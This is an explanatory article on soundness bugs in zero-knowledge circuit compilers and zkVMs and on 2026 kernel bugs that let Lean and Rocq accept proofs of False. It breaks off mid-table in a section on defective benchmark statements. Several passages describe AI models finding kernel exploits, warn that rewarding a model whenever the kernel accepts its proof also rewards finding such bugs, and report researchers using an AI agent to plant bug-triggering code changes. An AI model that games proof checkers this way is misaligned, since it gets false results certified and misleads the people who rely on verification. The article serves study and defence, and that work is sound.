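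Wrong constraints can also cause failures that honest users notice. Xiao and colleagues tested a Noir program that set a four-bit number to −1, which under the language's rules wraps round to 15. Noir's compiler turned it into the largest number in the whole finite set instead. The program's check that the value was 15 then failed, and the verifier rejected a valid proof. Noir's developers gave the bug high priority and released a patch immediately.

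### A flag that Noir left free

Watzinger and colleagues found a silent bug in Noir with a program a few lines long. The program uses Noir's standard library to multiply a fixed point on an elliptic curve by an input number. Multiplying by 0 gives the point at infinity, which acts as zero on the curve. This point has no ordinary coordinates, so Noir stores it as (0, 0) and sets a separate flag, `is_infinite`, to 1. The program returns 123 if the flag is 1 and 42 if it is 0.

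If $b$ is the flag, the if-statement amounts to the equation $output = 42 + 81b$. That equation is safe only if other constraints force $b$ to be 1 for the point at infinity and 0 for every other point. Noir's circuit constrained the coordinates, but nothing connected them to the flag. It therefore accepted the last row of this table as well as the first two:

| Witness | Input | Coordinates | Flag | Output |
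|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 123 |
| Honest | 1 | The fixed point | 0 | 42 |
| False | 1 | The fixed point | 1 | 123 |

The false witness describes a point that has ordinary coordinates and is also at infinity. Someone reading the short program would have found no mistake, because the fault was in the constraints behind the library call.

Watzinger and colleagues' tool, Liezz, found the bug by mixing values from the two honest runs. It had to keep the coordinates from one run and take the flag and output from the other, so switching runs when they first diverged did not work. The researchers later repeated the search ten times, each for up to seven days on one processor core, and it succeeded nine times. The median successful search took just over three days and about 124,000 generated programs. An earlier version of the program generator could not have found the bug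 because its programs never called library functions.

Noir's developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. Most fixes for the silent bugs Liezz found add constraints or block invalid values without changing honest runs.

Liezz also found a fault in Barretenberg, which earned the $70,000 bounty mentioned earlier. Noir's compiler had produced a correct intermediate form, but Barretenberg dropped constraints when it converted large ones into its own format. An auditor could have checked the source code and the intermediate form without finding anything wrong. This bug was much easier to find by testing because the weakened circuits accepted so many false values. All ten repeat searches succeeded, in a median of 81 minutes. Payy's loss also came from the Noir and Barretenberg software, though Tan and colleagues don't say whether it was the same bug.

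### Comparing programs that should behave alike

Testing a compiler on random programs usually requires a way of knowing what each program should do. Metamorphic testing avoids this need by comparing two runs whose results must agree. Xiao and colleagues give the example of software that finds the shortest route through a network of two-way roads. The shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If the software gives two different lengths, it has a bug, even if nobody knows the right length.

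Circuzz, which Hochrainer and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to circuit toolchains. It generates a random program and rewrites it without changing its meaning, for example by turning $a + b$ into $b + a$ or by adding 0. It then compiles both versions, runs them on the same inputs and reports any difference. The researchers found 16 bugs this way, and developers had fixed 15 by the time the paper came out.

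MTZK makes two kinds of change specific to zero-knowledge programs. It adds assertions that must be true, such as $x = x \cdot 1$, and it changes which inputs are private. Neither change should cause the verifier to reject a proof. Xiao and colleagues ran 30,000 programs through each of four compilers and got 10,107 failures. Two experts took more than half a month to sort these by cause and found 21 distinct bugs, of which developers have fixed 15. Ten of the 21 bugs were in the early stages that check and simplify the program, five were in the circuit optimiser and six were in the step that writes the final equations. One bug let a prover falsely prove that a private number was smaller than a public one when it was larger.

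Arguzz adapts the method to zkVMs, where each proof takes much longer, by combining the equivalent versions into one program that reports success only if they all agree. This tests them all in a single run. Arguzz then repeats the run with the deliberate prover errors that exposed RISC Zero's false remainder. The missing check behind the false remainder affected every instruction that used three registers, not just division, and the repair changed 43 files.

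| Tool | Systems tested | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Liezz (2026) | Circom, Corset, gnark, Noir | 13, including seven that affected soundness |
| Arguzz (2025) | RISC Zero, Nexus, Jolt, SP1, OpenVM, Pico | 11, including three that affected soundness, all in the first three systems |
| MTZK (2025) | ZoKrates, Noir, Cairo, Leo | 21, including six that malicious inputs could exploit |
| Circuzz (2024) | Circom, Corset, gnark, Noir | 16 |

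These totals don't rank the systems by safety. The researchers tested different versions for different lengths of time, and Noir appears in three of the four rows partly because it is popular.

Comparing honest runs can detect a wrong constraint, which may reject an honest witness, but not a missing one. Watzinger and colleagues found a wrong constraint produced by the software that converts Circom circuits for the Plonk proof system. The software flipped a sign in an equation, so the resulting circuit accepted some false witnesses and rejected some honest ones.

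Tests that use false witnesses can miss bugs that make the witness and the constraints wrong in the same way. In one such bug, Noir wrongly deleted type conversions before producing the witness generator, so the witness and the constraints agreed with each other but not with the source code. Liezz builds its false witnesses from honest runs, which were already wrong in this case. It found the bug again in only two of ten searches, both times because the software crashed. Circuzz's comparisons found it in all ten, with a median time of 45 minutes. Developers therefore need to run both kinds of test to catch both kinds of fault.

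### The OpenVM bug

Any of these tools could miss a mistake in a specialised library. Arguzz found no bugs in OpenVM, another zkVM, but its test programs consist of general arithmetic and processor instructions. In 2026 zkSecurity found a critical bug in OpenVM's library for checking pairings, the functions behind the Groth16 verification equation. Programs use such libraries to verify digital signatures or other proofs. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that a malicious prover could have used the bug, CVE-2026-46669, to forge any pairing equation.

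A pairing check first computes a number $f$, but many values of $f$ stand for the same answer. The second step raises $f$ to a large fixed power, which removes the ambiguity. In a small version modulo 13, two values of $f$ stand for the same answer if one is the other multiplied by a cube, and the second step raises $f$ to the fourth power. The pairing equation holds if the result is 1. It holds for $f = 8$, because $8^4 = 4096$, which is 1 modulo 13, but not for $f = 2$, because $2^4 = 16$, which is 3 modulo 13.

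Raising a real $f$ to such a large power is slow, so the prover can supply a shortcut. In the small version, $f^4$ is 1 exactly when $f$ is a cube, and the prover can show that 8 is a cube by supplying 2. The full method also lets the prover multiply $f$ by a scaling factor $s$, so the program checks

$$f \cdot s = c^3$$

where $c$ is the other number from the prover. This is safe as long as $s$ is a number that can't change the answer, meaning that $s^4 = 1$. In the real system, the program can make sure of this by checking that $s$ belongs to a particular smaller set of numbers, called a subfield. OpenVM's library left out that check. In the small version, a prover with the bad value $f = 2$ could then choose $s = 4$, and the equation would hold because 2 × 4 = 8 = 2³.

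The library worked normally for honest provers, who always supplied a legitimate factor. OpenVM's own proof system was sound, and it would have correctly proved that the program ran and that its faulty check returned "yes". Only programs that used the library were at risk. OpenVM fixed the library in version 1.6.0, and as far as zkSecurity knows, every partner building on OpenVM has upgraded.

An incomplete check in pairing code doesn't always fail silently. Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026) describes one that tested whether a point was on the curve but not whether it was in the right part of the curve. Scroll's sequencer, which executes transactions, handled points outside that part differently from its prover. If the two had reached different results, the network would have been unable to finalise its transactions, a disruption everyone would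 have noticed.

zkSecurity found the OpenVM bug with zkao, its AI auditor. The firm had first scanned OpenVM with general AI models, using a simple prompt and then instructions from its own experts. It repeated this when newer models came out. The models made valid observations and confidently rated several of them critical or high, but none was exploitable. zkao then ran for more than nine and a half hours and returned many findings. People at the firm looked through them quickly, and one stood out because it came with a detailed report and a small working demonstration.

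Chaliasos and Pham think the general models failed because a zkVM's parts depend so heavily on one another. An AI agent that reads one folder at a time can find every part secure and still miss a flaw in how they fit together. This is plausible for the OpenVM bug. The missing check is in one library, but only someone who knows that the scaling factor comes from an untrusted prover would see why it matters. Still, the comparison is weak evidence for zkao's design because it covers one codebase, zkSecurity makes the tool, and the general models may have had less time to search.

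### When the ordinary compiler is wrong

A zkVM's equations describe a processor, so developers don't need a new circuit for each program. They write the program in a language such as Rust, and an ordinary compiler turns it into instructions for that processor. The proof covers these instructions, not the source code. If the compiler makes a mistake, a sound zkVM will still prove that the mistranslated program ran correctly. SP1's machine-checked proofs don't cover this translation.

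Tan and colleagues measured this risk with 88 known bugs in the Rust compiler and in LLVM, which it uses for most of its optimisation. For each bug, they compiled a test program with two compilers that differed only in whether they contained the fix. The faulty compiler led to a wrong output on SP1 for 48 of the bugs and on Jolt for 46. The researchers didn't generate the proofs, which take a lot of computation, but a zkVM proves whatever its processor has run. For many of the tests, they put an old bug back into a recent compiler, so the results don't mean that current versions of SP1 contain 48 such bugs.

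Existing programs were fairly safe. The researchers took 13 programs from 10 popular SP1 projects and tried to build each one with and without each of the 48 bugs. Both builds worked in 552 cases. In 447 of these, the two results were identical byte for byte, so no input could have made them behave differently. Another nine differed only in layout. In the remaining 96, the code differed but the outputs matched on every input tried. That evidence is weaker, because the researchers tried at most 83 inputs per program. A compiler bug usually affects only code with a very particular structure, which most programs don't contain.

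An attacker could add such code on purpose. The researchers had an AI agent look for small changes to 20 SP1 projects that resembled ordinary optimisations, kept the source code correct and set off a known compiler bug. It succeeded for 12 of the 366 project-bug combinations it tried, in 11 of the projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. In eight cases, the program crashed on a valid input. In the other four, it produced a wrong output, which SP1 would have proved.

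One of those four was an image editor that proves a published picture is a signed photo with only the listed edits. With the change, a proof could certify that someone had darkened a photo when its pixels were the same as before. The bug responsible is in the official compiler for SP1 version 4. In another case, an Ethereum program declared a valid block invalid.

The researchers didn't submit any of the changes to real projects, so nobody knows how many a maintainer would have accepted. They rejected a thirteenth success because the code looked contrived. Seven of the 12 relied on the same bug, perhaps because the agent could read its earlier reports. But a reviewer who objected would probably have objected to the style, because the source code was correct and could even have been formally proved correct.

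### Thompson's compiler

Xiao and colleagues compare the danger of faulty circuit compilers to an attack that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. The source code of both the login program and the compiler would look clean, but using the altered compiler to rebuild the compiler from its clean source would produce another compiler with the backdoor.

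An accidental compiler bug is easier to remove than Thompson's backdoor because it is in the compiler's source code. Once someone finds it, developers can correct the code and rebuild. Accidental bugs also affect programs at random, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that they usually leave a given program unaffected. Thompson's backdoor affected only the programs he chose. Testing a compiler on thousands of random programs would be unlikely to trigger it, because none of them would be the login program.

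The attack that Tan and colleagues studied is easier to carry out than Thompson's, because the attacker doesn't have to touch the compiler. The compiler already contains an accidental bug, so the attacker only has to get a harmless-looking change into a program that somebody will compile with it. An attacker who finds a new bug and doesn't report it has a further advantage, since nobody can check for it.

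Tan and colleagues suggest that projects build each proposed change with both their usual compiler and one that contains the latest fixes, then compare the results. Most fixes leave a program's instructions unchanged, so differences would be rare enough to investigate. The comparison would have flagged all 12 of the agent's changes. It wouldn't reveal a bug that nobody has reported, because both compilers would contain it. It would also miss a backdoor like Thompson's if both compilers descended from the same infected one.

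## Lean and Rocq, 2026: kernels that accepted proofs of false statements

When a circuit compiler drops a constraint, no later step catches the mistake. In a proof assistant, by contrast, the kernel checks whatever the translation software produces before accepting a theorem, so nearly everything depends on the kernel. In 2026 people found more than a dozen ways to get false statements past the kernels of Lean and Rocq, many with the help of AI models.

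### One proof of False is enough

Lean has a built-in statement, `False`, that nobody should be able to prove, because every other statement follows from it. Suppose someone has proved both that a number is even and that it isn't. Because the number is even, the statement "the number is even or 2 + 2 = 5" is true. But the number isn't even, so 2 + 2 = 5. The same argument works with any other statement in place of 2 + 2 = 5. With a proof of `False`, it takes one more line to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, or its negation, or that an unsafe program is safe.

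A kernel bug doesn't affect theorems whose proofs never use it, but the kernel's acceptance is no longer enough to show that a theorem is true, at least when the proof comes from someone who might have used the bug. Mathematicians now rely on that acceptance for some very long proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem among formalised results.

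Few people write formal proofs out in full. Most use tactics, programs that search for a proof and fill in the details. Tactics are long and often have bugs, but a faulty tactic usually produces a proof that the kernel rejects. Designers therefore try to keep the kernel small, so that people have to trust a few thousand lines of code instead of every tactic anyone has written.

There are two main ways to do this. Isabelle uses one that Robin Milner devised about fifty years ago, which Paulson (2026) describes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* The programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules of inference can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof. Lean and Rocq store the proof as a complete object, which their kernels check and anyone can check again with different software. The two systems are closely related, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes Rocq as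 Lean's older brother.

### Metaprograms, exported proofs and Comparator

A tactic is one kind of metaprogram, which is code that constructs part of a file's contents while Lean is processing the file. Normally, Lean's frontend translates what the user wrote, checks it and passes the result to the kernel. A metaprogram can skip the frontend and give the kernel a definition directly. It also runs in the same process as the kernel, so it can interfere with the kernel's memory, and it can do other damage to the user's computer.

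*Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. The guide counts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" as malicious, regardless of intent.

To check a proof written in good faith, it is enough to look for the blue check marks in the editor and have Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. The list exposes unfinished proofs, because Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom. A more suspicious user can run lean4checker, which reads the compiled project and rechecks its proofs with the kernel. But the compiled .olean files are essentially pieces of memory that Lean loads without validating, and an attacker can corrupt them.

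Comparator checks proofs from a prover the user doesn't trust at all. The user writes the theorem's statement in one file, and the prover supplies another file containing the same statement with a proof. Comparator builds the prover's file in a sandbox, which restricts what its code can do to the computer. It then exports the result as text that gives every definition and proof in full. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through Lean's kernel. Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, developed Comparator for competitions in which AI models submit proofs.

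The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* tool lists what the user still has to trust, including the sandbox, the operating system and the kernel. Users can rely less on Lean's kernel by also running nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, because a false proof then has to pass both.

An exploit from January 2026 shows why the text export matters. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presents a Lean file of about twenty lines that the kernel accepted as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The file gave the kernel a malformed object in place of a natural number. Under the kernel's fast arithmetic, this object was neither greater than a certain bound nor less than or equal to it, which is a contradiction. Lean listed only one axiom for the proof, a standard one. The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, another tool for checking untrusted proofs,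 because both read .olean files, which preserved the malformed object. Exporting the object as text turned it into an ordinary number, so the contradiction disappeared and Comparator rejected the proof. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours.

People disagreed about whether this was a kernel bug. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, argued that the kernel can assume well-formed input, and suspected that someone could trick Rocq's kernel in a similar way. SafeVerify's developer thought that a kernel with its own fast arithmetic should make it robust. Honest counts of kernel bugs can therefore differ, depending on whether they include this case.

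### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug publicly. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, pushed a fix an hour later, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

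The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which are kinds of data that a user defines by listing the ways to build them. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because trees appear inside another type, the list. Lean's kernel handles nesting by making its own copy of the list type, specialised to trees, and checking the two definitions together. The Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive quotes a comment in the kernel's code that describes this step.

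Some types take an argument that their values never use. For example, a box type might take one argument for the kind of thing inside and another for a label that has no effect on the contents. When the kernel copied such a type, it left out the label. It then checked only the copy, so it never examined the label. An attacker could put an ill-formed expression there and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

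Lean's frontend does check that argument, so only a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug. Comparator didn't catch it, because the bad expression was still there after the export to text and Lean's kernel accepted it again.

Nanoda did examine the argument, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression takes a field from a structure, a kernel has to check that the structure has the right type, and the old nanoda didn't. For the argument that Lean ignored, the Collatz proof used an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's newer version had contained the fix for about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO suggested that AI models had simply become good enough to find bugs like these. If the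 model did use the report, publishing a fix for one checker gave attackers one of the two bugs they needed to fool anyone who hadn't updated.

A third kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's official kernel. Carneiro had ported the code for inductive types from the official kernel, and the port also lacked the check. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page on a public site that tests Lean kernels, describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro is also trying to prove lean4lean's code correct. That work had exposed one soundness bug by 2024, but it hadn't reached inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have revealed the Collatz bug.

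People noticed this error because the accepted proof was supposed to settle a famous problem. The kernel could have accepted a false lemma in the middle of a long, dull proof in the same way, and nobody would have had a reason to examine it. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean again reported that the proof used no axioms. The advisory warns that a project could inherit false results from a malicious library. It also says that no stable release contained the fix, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates that release to 28 July, five days before the advisory.

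Repairing a kernel is more useful than repairing Orchard's circuit was, because Lean's users can run old proofs through the repaired kernel and see which ones fail. The Lean Kernel Arena does this with Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and in late November the current versions of Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accepted the library. Mathlib therefore doesn't depend on any of the bugs that developers have fixed.

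### The other bugs of 2026

The Collatz bug was one of many. In March, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 had produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's repository appeared, Lean FRO had fixed a different kernel bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who found it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had accepted certain definitions containing variables that referred to nothing. Only a malicious metaprogram running alongside the kernel could exploit this, and Comparator's users were not at risk. According to the release notes, such a program could already cheat in more direct ways.

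The next regular release, on 10 August, included these repairs and others. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs and one possible one. Two of the five could get a false proof past Comparator if the user relied on Lean's kernel alone. One was the Collatz bug, and the other arose because the kernel did not account for some types that might turn out to be propositions.

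Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, all found with the company's internal models. A patch blocked them on 21 August. The Lean Language Reference describes them in *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), its notes for the September release.

One proof of a false statement exploited a shortcut meant to save time. While checking a proof, the kernel repeatedly tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never matches unequal expressions, but it can miss a true match. It might match A with B and B with C, yet fail to match A with C. The kernel also stored its successful matches in groups, and once A, B and C were in the same group, it would match A with C. That match is right in principle, but it meant the kernel could reject a match at one stage and accept it at another. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains how a crafted definition exploited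 this inconsistency. The kernel generated a recursion rule that supplied only three of the four inputs a step needed, and the mismatch led to a proof of `False`. Lean's kernel made the same error when it rechecked the exported proof. It now stores each result separately and checks the recursion rules it generates, which it previously accepted unchecked.

Another proof of a false statement relied on the kernel mistaking a proof for data. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable, so it must not let anyone extract data from them. If one proof contained a 0 and another a 1, extracting those values would give 0 = 1. The kernel therefore has to check whether a value is a proof before it extracts anything. When it couldn't simplify the value's type far enough to tell, it treated the value as data instead of rejecting the expression. Nanoda also accepted the resulting proof,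 though the developers believe that lean4lean would not have. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), they then had to apply the same fix to another file, which contained its own copy of the faulty check.

The last route was through Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean programs run. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when none remain. The 32-bit counter could go up to about 4.3 billion. Pushing it past that limit could make the runtime free memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to get a proof of `False` accepted on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

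The August patch also replaced the old version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, that Lean's portable Linux releases had been using. Older versions of GMP had bugs that could, in rare cases, make Lean's kernel accept wrong results.

In September, shortly after Anthropic announced its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a much shorter one. While testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the company had found a disagreement between two versions of a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When the requested position was extremely large, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean lets users prove some facts by running compiled code and trusting the answer, so a user could prove both results and derive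 a contradiction. Lean displayed its usual blue check marks for the resulting proof.

This bug was outside the kernel, and it wasn't silent. Running compiled code adds an axiom to the list that Lean prints, so users can see that the proof depends on the compiler. Comparator rejects such proofs. The Lean team fixed the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report, and the disagreement itself after five days.

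| Finding in 2026 | Where the fault was | Comparator with only Lean's kernel | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed number (January) | What the kernel assumes about its input | Rejects the proof | Not needed |
| Meaningless variables (July) | Kernel | Not affected | Not needed |
| Collatz (July) | Kernel | Accepted the proof | Old version accepted it, repaired version rejects it |
| Unrecognised propositions (August) | Kernel | Affected | Gives protection |
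| Stored matches (August) | Kernel | Accepted the proof | Rejects it |
| Data extracted from a proof (August) | Kernel | Accepted the proof | Accepted it |
| Counter overflow (August) | Runtime | Probably affected | Not affected |
| String slicing (September) | Compiled code | Not affected | Not needed |

As far as anyone has reported, exploiting any of these faults takes deliberately constructed input. A mathematician writing ordinary proofs would almost certainly never have run into one. The GMP bugs are the most likely exception, since a legitimate calculation with huge numbers might conceivably have triggered one.

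That is good news for Mathlib, whose contributors want their theorems to be true, but it is less reassuring for proofs by AI models. A developer who rewards a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof also rewards it for finding a kernel bug, even if nobody intended an attack. De Moura expects more such cases, and Brossard quotes him as saying that AIs "are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

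### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, published his criticism of Lean's design on 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix. He thinks that Lean and Rocq put too much into their kernels, and he blames their reliance on proof objects. Defenders of proof objects say that an independent program can recheck them, but Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that the original kernel had accepted, and nanoda had just failed to catch this one. He compares storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that the spare doesn't work either when the first car breaks down from the strain.

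The Collatz bug supports his complaint about size. In Isabelle's main logic, software outside the kernel constructs inductive types from simpler definitions, and if that software makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. Inductive types are built into Lean's kernel, so it needs its own code for copying nested ones, and the missing check belonged in that code. Breitner had already proposed, in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, moving the construction of nested types out of the kernel and leaving only a simpler check inside. If Lean had adopted something like this, the same programming error would probably have led to a rejected proof.

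The other bugs give Paulson's argument mixed support. Lean's kernel stores matches because deciding whether two expressions are equal takes a lot of computing in Lean's logic. It takes much less in Isabelle's, so Paulson could reasonably cite the bug involving stored matches too. But the counter overflow and the faulty arithmetic library have nothing to do with the size of the kernel, since even a tiny kernel needs memory and arithmetic.

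His argument against proof objects is weaker. Comparator stopped the January exploit by writing the proof out as text and reading it back, which requires a stored proof. Stored proofs also let everyone recheck Mathlib after each repair.

Paulson's claim about independent checkers was probably fair when he made it, but it no longer holds up well. An OpenAI agent used the stored-matches bug to build two false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted and nanoda rejects. Nanoda didn't discover the bug, so it didn't quite do what Paulson was asking for. Still, Comparator would have rejected either proof if nanoda had been switched on.

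### De Moura's case for more kernels

De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the Collatz case, arguing that independent checking still works, because it took two different bugs to defeat it, and that users need to keep both kernels up to date. The table mostly supports this. Five of the eight faults got past, or probably could have got past, Comparator with Lean's kernel alone, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped four of those five.

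The bug that nanoda missed shows the limits of this approach. Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in a different language, and it still treated an undecided case in the same wrong way. One possible reason is that developers of new kernels have little to copy except the official one. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), a discussion of the test site, Breitner wrote that the specification for external checkers was unclear and asked whether it was simply whatever the official kernel does. If so, developers will consult the official kernel when in doubt and may copy its mistakes. Yet lean4lean, which Carneiro ported directly, apparently avoided this bug, so the origin of a kernel's code is only a rough guide to which bugs it shares.

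The Collatz proof also shows that an attacker who has studied two kernels can fool both by putting an exploit for each into one proof. A second kernel still protects well against accidental errors, because a mistake that fools one kernel is unlikely to fool the other.

In October, Lean FRO extended the defence with a new command, `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Its `--paranoid` mode adds four other kernels, including nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, a new kernel that Claude wrote in Lean under Breitner's close supervision. This mode also runs a version of Lean's kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, so that corruption doesn't lead to a wrong answer.

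Claude also proved con-leche consistent. The proof shows that for any collection of theorems con-leche accepts, there is a mathematical structure in which all of them are true. `False` isn't true in any structure, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. A missing check like the one behind the Collatz bug would have made its consistency impossible to prove. Con-leche can still check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

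The proof covers con-leche's source code, but people run the compiled program, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make it accept an invalid proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron is the fourth extra kernel. A false proof that exploited a bug in Lean's compiler would be very unlikely to exploit one in the Rust compiler too. Running both kernels is therefore a practical defense against the kind of problem Tan and colleagues found with SP1, where correct source code became an incorrect program.

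This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The risk is probably small, because con-leche's code is one of the Lean Kernel Arena's test projects, and nanoda and lean4lean both accept it.

Con-leche also gives no verdict on some input. In late November it refused six of the arena's 150 valid proofs, so it isn't complete. Such refusals are inconvenient for users but easy to notice, and they can't certify anything false.

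### What the bug counts can show

Both sides can cite the number of known bugs, but that number depends heavily on how hard people have looked. Lean 4.28.0 already accepted the exploits behind the Collatz and stored-matches bugs, several releases before anyone reported them. The sudden run of discoveries between July and September came because capable AI models and people at an AI company started searching, not because Lean's kernel had become worse.

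The same problem affects comparisons with Isabelle. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and writes that for all he knows "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". A shorter list of known bugs would favour his design only if people had searched Isabelle as hard as they searched Lean. In a fair test, the same AI model would attack each system with the same budget, and the testers would decide beforehand whether to count tricks like the malformed number.

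The arena gives a fairer comparison between Lean kernels, since they all receive the same tests. In late November it listed 36 checkers, some of them different builds of the same program, and 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven of the checkers accepted none of the invalid proofs. The other nine accepted at least one, including metalean-fast, which still accepted the arena's version of the Collatz exploit. The arena's tests are public, though, so a developer can fix a kernel until it passes them all, and a perfect score shows only that the kernel avoids known mistakes.

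The new checks also help only if someone runs them on the proof. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that AI-generated Lean code can be strong evidence for a theorem, but only after further tests, and that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers. Even then, someone has to read the statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) submitted a deliberately misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture to an online version of Comparator. It passed all six kernel checks, and none of the kernels had made a mistake.

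## Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Karazoupis's proof about Goldbach's conjecture was valid, but it did not prove what people would have assumed. This can happen in several ways. A theorem's hypotheses may be impossible to satisfy, so that it applies to nothing. A definition may not mean what its name suggests. Or the proof may cover only part of the software that people run.

### Impossible hypotheses

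FormalMath, a large collection of problems for testing AI provers, includes one about a sequence of whole numbers. For every positive $n$, the sum of $a_d$ over the divisors $d$ of $n$ is $2^n$. The task is to prove that $n$ divides $a_n$. The first four terms are 2, 2, 6 and 12, and each is divisible by its position in the sequence.

The Lean version leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and its library defines 0 as having no divisors. For $n = 0$, the hypothesis therefore requires an empty sum, which is 0, to equal $2^0$, which is 1. No sequence can satisfy this, so the theorem is vacuous, and a prover could use the same hypothesis to prove any conclusion, such as that every term is 7.

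*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists this problem and a similar one from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. In the CombiBench problem, $N$ is the shortest distance after which an infinite word repeats. The Lean version required that no number below $N$ be a period. But 0 is below $N$, and moving a word by 0 places never changes it, so the requirement could not be met. The developers have since corrected the statement.

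### Misleading definitions

Lean's library defines a result for every arithmetic operation, even where mathematicians would leave it undefined. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. These conventions are harmless as long as people remember them.

Another FormalMath problem became false in its Lean version because someone forgot that subtraction there stops at 0. The problem is to prove that $M$, the set of numbers $a^2 + 1$, lies inside $N$, the set of numbers $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers. In ordinary arithmetic this is true. The second expression equals $(b-2)^2 + 1$, so $N$ contains 1, 2, 5, 10, ..., and $M$ contains the same numbers except 1. In the Lean version, $b^2 - 4b$ is 0 when $b$ is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the whole expression is 5. The number 2 is then in $M$ but not in $N$, so the Lean statement is false and no prover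 can solve it.

A misleading definition can also make a theorem too easy to prove. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) mentions a formalisation in kinetic theory, the study of large numbers of moving particles, in which one statement referred to a "test class" of functions. Lean accepted the proof, but a human reviewer then noticed that the class contained only the function that is zero everywhere.

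### How common these defects are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. Besides FormalMath and CombiBench, they covered miniF2F (olympiad-level problems), ProofNet (undergraduate exercises) and ProverBench (mostly textbook examples). Several have competing versions, so the audit covered 13 files with 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates.

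The researchers wrote programs that search Lean statements for typical mistakes. When one of these programs finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the divisor can't be 0, and it issues a warning if it fails. Others look for numbers that disprove the theorem, or for hypotheses that contradict each other. The programs produced 4,833 findings, and for 398 of them the researchers count the defect as mechanically certified. The table gives the results for eight of the 13 versions:

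| Collection | Problems | All findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
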